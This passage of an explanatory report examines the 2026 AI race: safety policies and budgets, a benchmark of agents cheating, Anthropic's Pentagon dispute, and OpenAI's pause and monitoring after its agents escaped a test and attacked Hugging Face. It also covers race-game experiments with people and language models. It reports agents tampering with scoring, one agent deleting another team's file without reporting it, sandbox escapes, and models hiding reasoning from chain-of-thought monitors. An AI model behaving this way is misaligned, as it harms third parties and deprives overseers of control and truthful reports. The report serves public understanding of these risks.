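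The 2025 policy was stricter about a similar threshold. It required, at a minimum, security good enough to stop a state from stealing any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The 2026 policy recommends security of roughly that strength to the industry, but Anthropic itself promises only research projects that aim for it. The older rule might not have stopped anything by late 2026, because it applied to individual models and Anthropic says none has crossed the threshold. But the next model could cross it, and the policy would no longer require that level of security. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

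### What companies spend on safety

Competitive pressure could also affect how much a company spends on safety, but no frontier developer is known to publish a full safety budget, and the available figures measure different things.

| Company | Figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, promised to one team | How much the team received |
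| Anthropic | 5–10% of employees expected to work on security and related tasks, as of 2025 | Staff working on alignment, and the actual number |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024 | How many people it started with |
| Microsoft | More than 400 people working on responsible AI by 2024, over half of them full-time | How many worked on catastrophic risks rather than privacy or fairness |

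Comparable figures for Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to be public. Google DeepMind's growth rates mean its team nearly doubled, while OpenAI's seems to have shrunk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was estimating from outside the company, and some people's work was hard to classify.

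Even complete figures could mislead, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, serves both safety and sales. One company might count that work as safety spending and another as product development, so the first would look more careful without doing anything different. Percentages can also mislead, because a company with 5% of its 5,000 employees on safety has 250 safety staff, while one with 10% of its 1,000 employees on safety has 100.

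The time allowed for testing has changed more visibly. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing the company's newer models had only days. Four days later, in the announcement that contained the competitor clause, OpenAI said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower work by experts. Automation can fit more tests into a week, so a shorter period does not prove that OpenAI tested less. But a GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had been found only two months into testing, and a company that allows a week could miss such problems.

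Publications are easier to count. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. This count gives minor and major results equal weight and leaves out research that companies keep secret.

The secrecy weakens Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, because the company needs strong evidence of their precautions and they do not publish enough. METR's access to Anthropic's private data shows that an outsider can examine such evidence without the company making all of it public, although Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review. If rivals accepted similar inspections, the promise would be more likely to take effect.

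### Outside grades and measured behaviour

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, independent graders combined the available evidence into one overall grade for each company. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. The index did not cover Microsoft.

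SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, had published its own scores earlier that year. It also ranked Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) highest and xAI (18%) lowest of the same five companies, but it placed Meta (22%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%). The middle rankings differ partly because SaferAI concentrates on risk management, while the Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of practices. Both organizations rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company can improve its grade by writing better documents.

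Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, instead measures what AI agents do. In one test from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, it gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

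| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

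Models from the same company cheat at very different rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A company's average would therefore depend heavily on which of its models Gray Swan tested, and a buyer learns more from a model's own score than from its developer's reputation.

The small differences near the top are less certain. Faisal reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. Chance cannot explain the gap between those models and Grok 4.7. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

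The results do not closely match the companies' stated strategies. OpenAI has argued most plainly for general AI, yet its models cheated least. Anthropic has written one of the most detailed safety policies, but Claude Opus 5 did worse than Gemini 4 Neon. Moonshot deliberately weakened its model's hacking skills, but this evidently did not make the model honest, since InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists the company among the makers of open models that ranked near the bottom.

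A different test can also change the order. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material an agent was reading. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, four months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat their way to higher scores. That same month, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

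Cheating is also a fault that customers notice, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix it. OpenAI's low rate is good evidence that a company racing towards general AI can make its agents more reliable, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a precaution that customers cannot see and rivals do not take.

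## February to September 2026: when one company held back alone

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted limits that their rivals were free to ignore. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for two purposes, and later withheld from the public its best model for finding software flaws. OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed a model. These episodes come closest to showing what happens when a real company is careful alone.

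### Claude and the Defense Department

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department (now also called the Department of War) to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

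Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a separate reason for each limit. American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for any lawful use would therefore permit such surveillance. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. He offered to help the department improve them.

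He also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither limit had so far slowed the military's use of Claude. The limits therefore did the company little harm until the government reacted to them. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before publicly applied to an American company. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

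OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The military can reach the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own filters on them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. But Anthropic banned autonomous warfare outright, while OpenAI's contract bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which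 may be true of a drone that has lost contact with its base. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets for weapons that stay connected, so preventing that depends heavily on OpenAI's filters and staff.

On March 2, OpenAI and the department added wording that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data. Amodei had complained about this gap in the law four days earlier. OpenAI took on classified work while Anthropic was losing it, but it also got written agreement to part of what Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI might have asked for this anyway, since it said it already shared the aim. It also asked the department to offer every laboratory the same terms and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

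### What the refusal cost

Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label affected Claude only where they used it directly in the department's contracts. But Anthropic's executives said the label could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's expected revenue, and possibly billions if contractors broadly cut ties, according to *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*. One customer paused a $15 million deal, and two financial firms held up deals worth a combined $80 million while they sought better terms. Anthropic was fighting the label at the time, so it had a reason to stress the damage.

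The public also reacted to the dispute. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that Claude reached the top of Apple's US ranking of free apps on February 28, ahead of ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent sales projected over a year) was then close to $20 billion, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. The dispute was too recent to have caused much of that increase, and demand for the company's coding tools was probably a larger cause.

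Investors did not leave either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the share prospectus Anthropic published in October showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to a rise in the company's value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. He puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. Losing a few hundred million dollars in sales would hurt a company of that size without threatening it, but might have forced a smaller developer to give in.

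The courts have not settled whether a government may punish a developer in this way. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of the department's two designations as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

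The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps control over what its model refuses to do. OpenAI's agreement gives it "full discretion" over its safety filters, so a future dispute could expose it to the same argument. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court probably would.

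### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

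The public waited about two months. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, which Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, described as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. About a week later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 did roughly as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. The gap between when the two models were finished may have been longer or shorter, since neither company announces a model on the day it finishes training. OpenAI put filters on GPT-5.5 to block attacks, so the release did not simply give attackers what Anthropic had withheld.

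Anthropic held back for too long under the rule that a company can delay for safety only as long as its lead lasts, but it did not obviously suffer. This is probably because it withheld one model and kept selling the rest. A company that holds back only the most dangerous of its many products gives up much less than one that stops all development. The head start may have been useful even if it was short, because once a software maker repairs a flaw, no later model can exploit it, whoever builds the model.

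OpenAI also limited access when it released Astra in September, reserving the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this step with Anthropic's restriction on Mythos. But OpenAI's own framework required strong safeguards for such a model, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes Mythos Preview as proof that AI models now matter to national security, and argues for binding rules rather than relying on this kind of restraint alone. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Under such a rule, a developer that withheld a dangerous model would no longer have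 to worry that a rival was about to sell one.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. It had immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

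OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider slowdown that followed. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In the same weeks, it found that Astra, its next major model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted work on it.

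| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, perhaps six weeks in all |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From August 7 until OpenAI had secured each part |
| Astra's release | Until September 3, 27 days after OpenAI announced the problem |

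OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did publish one figure, a 30-minute limit for ruling out false alarms from its new monitoring system. The system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If the system flags a serious violation, the safety, security and research teams are alerted and must pause the work unless they can establish within that time that the alarm was false.

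This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A laboratory with no spare chips would therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work, and a job that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. A rival that skips the monitoring avoids this moderate safety tax. The need for extra computing power is also permanent, whereas the pause was a single loss of time.

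Some of this was repair work more than restraint. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix its laboratory, whatever its rivals do. The repairs did not end the problem, because another agent escaped and this led OpenAI to pause in September.

Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also escaped from controls, but neither is known to have paused training in response. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of all three companies asking them to keep their written promises to stop. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise, which the company had given up in February.

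The incident changed the argument about stopping alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the laboratories were not in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the danger had become so great that it was irrational for anyone to keep working on capabilities at a frontier laboratory, and that each laboratory that stopped would make it easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz quoted this argument in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and did not quite accept it, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. He was glad that OpenAI was slowing down, and wrote that he would not help restart its capabilities work without far better assurances than it had given in public.

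### The Astra delay

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's hacking ability as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On the night of August 6, the company decided it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, had reached that level. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it told the White House it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of hacking risks before. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, which is different from slowing its development.

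On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests designed to draw the models into attacking the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

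The delay may explain only part of Astra's better behaviour. OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, some of which affected stages of training well before August. The extra weeks seem to have mattered more for monitoring, further testing and the laboratory's security. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

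Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days. OpenAI told reporters that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis disagreed, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, and trailed Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. It did better as a coding agent, matching Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

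An earlier release would probably not have raised those scores. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales to the delay, and Meta had time to release a model that took attention from Astra's launch. The delay may also have set back later models, because the large run that resumed on August 28 was for future versions of Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that the pace of OpenAI's releases had already fallen behind its rivals', but offered no way to separate the effect of the pause from ordinary delays.

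### Did anyone follow?

| Episode | What rivals did | What the company gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on military use | OpenAI took classified work, then obtained a ban on tracking Americans with bought data | Anthropic lost defence work and gained app users |
| Mythos Preview | OpenAI reached similar ability within weeks, and later limited access to Astra's hacking skills | Selected organisations got a head start on repairs |
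| Pause after Hugging Face | Anthropic and Meta reported escapes, with no known pause | OpenAI lost research time and won some credit from critics |
| Astra delay | Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 | OpenAI lost some weeks of sales |

Limits on how customers may use a model seem to have spread more easily than delays. This makes commercial sense, because a company that restricts a few uses can still sell the model for everything else, while a company that delays a model gives up all sales of it for a time. Nobody copied the delays, which are the most useful kind of restraint for pacing.

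The effect of holding back on trust is harder to judge. Anthropic's refusal was popular with app users but made the company unacceptable to the Pentagon. OpenAI's pause did little to reassure Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on September 8, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Four cases are very weak evidence about what rivals usually do. Even if rivals normally copied half of all delays, there would be a one-in-four chance that they copied neither of OpenAI's two. Those delays also overlapped, so they hardly count as separate tests. All four cases involve the same two companies, both rich enough to absorb a loss in a market that was growing fast. The cases also include only restraint that became public, so a developer that quietly dropped a dangerous project, or copied a rival's precaution without announcing it, would not appear.

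No one can know what would have happened if the companies had chosen differently. Anthropic might have grown faster if it had accepted Hegseth's terms, but it might also have lost staff and customers who admired its refusal. OpenAI might have gained a month by releasing Astra in August, or the model might have caused a disaster that hurt the company far more than the delay did.

Still, the two companies drew a fairly consistent lesson. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by early September, AI executives and researchers increasingly described a race they could not safely slow on their own. Anthropic gave investors a similar message in October. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also told investors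 that it would lose to competitors if it failed to automate its own research.

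## July and August 2026: experiments with people and language models in a simulated race

Researchers can run a simulated race hundreds of times under fixed rules, which they cannot do with the episodes of 2026. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which people played a version of the race game that Han and colleagues had analysed mathematically. In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported what happened when language models played it.

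### The rules

Two players each run a company. In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment, then see what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Each round also pays a small income:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The amounts are in an experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and the players never know which round will be the last. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied companies get 50 each.

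At the end of the race, a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that loses the race faces no setback, however often it played Unsafe.

### A short race worked by hand

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race ends after five rounds.

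| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | A's steps so far | B's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units, including the prize. It played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36% chance of losing all of that, and its expected earnings are 69.4 units. B keeps its 6.6 units, or about 13p.

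If A had played Safe in round five, the companies would have tied. Each would have had 57 units and a 24% chance of losing them, for expected earnings of 43.3 units. A's last Unsafe move therefore increased its own expected earnings by 26 units and reduced B's by nearly 37. There was an 80% chance that the race would continue, in which case B would have needed an Unsafe move to catch up if A played Safe.

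### What a calculating player would do

The table gives a company's average earnings over a whole race if both companies make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60%, the game is a stag hunt, and a player should choose Safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will too, which is almost the same confidence company A needed in the earlier example. At 90%, a player needs to be only 3% sure.

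Players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race, that win is worth about 99 units even at the 90% level, so a careful player has to be ready to retaliate. At the 90% level, a player can also earn more by losing than by tying. Against an always-Unsafe rival, a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for tying for first place.

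### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025. They paid each person £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on play. 340 people finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The main analysis covers 338 players, with an average age of 28. About 44% were South African.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance: that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

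| Maximum risk | Players | Share of choices that were Unsafe, from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The difference between 60% and 90% was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. The sample was too small to rule out a slight effect, but a large one would have shown up. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had each player choose among six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. That choice did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe in the race.

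The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe modestly more often than those in the 60% group, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of players in the 60% group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

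The null result between 60% and 90% is probably the most useful finding for policy. The extra risk should have made caution attractive to almost anyone who did the calculation, but it had no effect. If managers respond the same way, increasing an already large penalty may do little to slow a race.

### Falling behind, or copying the rival?

Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that falling behind drives people to play Unsafe. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would then have a 57% chance.

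This result is fragile, because it was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern was if anything the opposite, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 80%, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Some of this increase may come from pairs that were more reckless throughout. The researchers' preplanned analysis accounts for such pairs, and in it the increase shrinks to about a third and narrowly misses statistical significance.

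The researchers found all these patterns by searching the data after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. They recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they never varied it. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully people would have played with a smaller prize or no rival.

Even so, the copying fits the stag hunt better than the idea that some people are simply reckless. It also gives some support to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators.

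### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares people with seven models, most of them small, cheap versions. In the two-company races, each model played against a copy of itself.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

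These averages hide large differences in how the models played. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the 10% level and, as its average implies, hardly ever at the other two. This pattern earns two companies the most between them. GPT-5-nano played Safe most of the time at every level. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% at the highest.

People varied much more than any one model. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns and found people in all of them, while every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it hardly helped to predict what GPT-5-nano would do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models in another repeated game and found that none consistently matched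 both how much people cooperate and how they respond to a change of partner.

The line in the prompt that described the company's executive had the largest effect. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference.

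Only two small OpenAI models played in races with three to five companies:

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

There is no steady rise as companies join, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of more rivals, because adding companies also made safety less affordable. The companies share a fixed income of 4 units a round, and each Safe company pays 1 for its precautions. If all of them play Safe, three companies earn a third of a unit each, while five lose 0.2 each.

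It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on only one model, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models may do far better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that they understood the game.

### If companies take advice from AI

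An executive who asks a model how to respond to a rival is asking it to play something like this game. In a survey that Business Today (2026) reported in May, 64% of chief executives said they were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. Actual use may be much lower. Fortune (2026) described a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in which nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week. AI developers probably rely on their own models more than these executives rely on AI.

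The prompt's effect is concerning because a company that describes itself as bold may get a much riskier plan than a cautious company would, and then treat it as independent analysis. The choice of model matters too, since two rivals that both consult Claude Opus 5 might both hold back at the 60% level, while two that consult a Gemini model might both rush. The experiment did not test different models against each other, so its results don't cover rivals that consult different ones.

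Models can also give everyone the same advice. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina) reports that leading models chose the same fashionable business strategies almost regardless of a company's circumstances. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this research covered seven models and 15,000 simulations, and that rewording the question often made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also tend to make the same mistakes. Two companies in a stag hunt could benefit from shared advice to be careful, but if their models made the same mistake about the danger, no competitor would be left to correct it.

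An AI that acts for a company may also behave differently from one that only advises it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players must together contribute 120 units over ten rounds to avoid a possible disaster. If the chance of disaster is below 50%, the group does better on average by contributing nothing. Three of the models could usually identify which choice would earn more at a given risk, but when they played, they contributed about the same amount whatever the risk.

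People can delegate to machines without becoming less careful. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) found that people cooperated more in a similar game when artificial agents acted for them.

### How far this carries over to real developers

The prize in the race was worth £2. People may gamble with £2 for excitement, or to finish sooner, even if they would not gamble with a company. The high rate of Unsafe play at the 90% level is therefore weak evidence that an executive would accept similar odds.

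The game also leaves out the danger that one company's system poses to everyone else. At the 90% level, a player can let a reckless rival win and keep 16.6 units. If the rival's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, that figure would fall to about 1.7, and losing on purpose would no longer protect the player. Huynh and colleagues' game includes a shared danger, and one careless player could make a careful group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when a Qwen model that tended to stop contributing in the last round replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. That game has no race, however, so neither experiment combines a reward for speed with a danger to everyone.

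No laws, staff or customers intervene in either game, so players do not come under outside pressure as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Players also cannot talk to each other, sign an agreement or call for regulation.

Perhaps the largest difference from a real race is that each player learned of every Unsafe move as soon as the round ended. A real developer usually has to guess how careful its rivals are from product releases, published policies and rumours, so it may become careless because it wrongly believes a rival has been, or fail to notice a rival's restraint.

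## July to December 2026: companies ask for a slower pace, and what followed

Unlike the players in these experiments, real developers could ask for different rules. In the second half of 2026, their employees, and then their leaders, asked governments to help all developers slow down.

### From a staff letter to the chief executives

In late July, employees of rival developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by July 30, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On one list of 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

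The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, so the request had support from management as well as staff. They asked for the means to slow down and left open when to use them, a milder request than the 2023 letter's call for a six-month halt to training. On July 29 Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios described a growing agreement among the people building AI that a slowdown might soon be necessary, and that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

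In "An Alien Mind", published on September 6, Pachocki gave a technical reason for slowing down. To check a model's behaviour, OpenAI relies mainly on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reported that this check was becoming less reliable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages in training. Newer models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

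He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards. But he also said OpenAI was still directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Company A in the earlier example reasons the same way when it doubts that B will be careful.

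Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to the danger surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he judged current models low-risk. Berkowitz reports that 51 days before the midterm elections, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that it could act. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

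Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the morning of September 12, and by that evening Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed it. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies probably had that motive, but it does not explain everything, since Pachocki wrote his essay before Coxon resigned, and both he and Amodei had signed the July letter.

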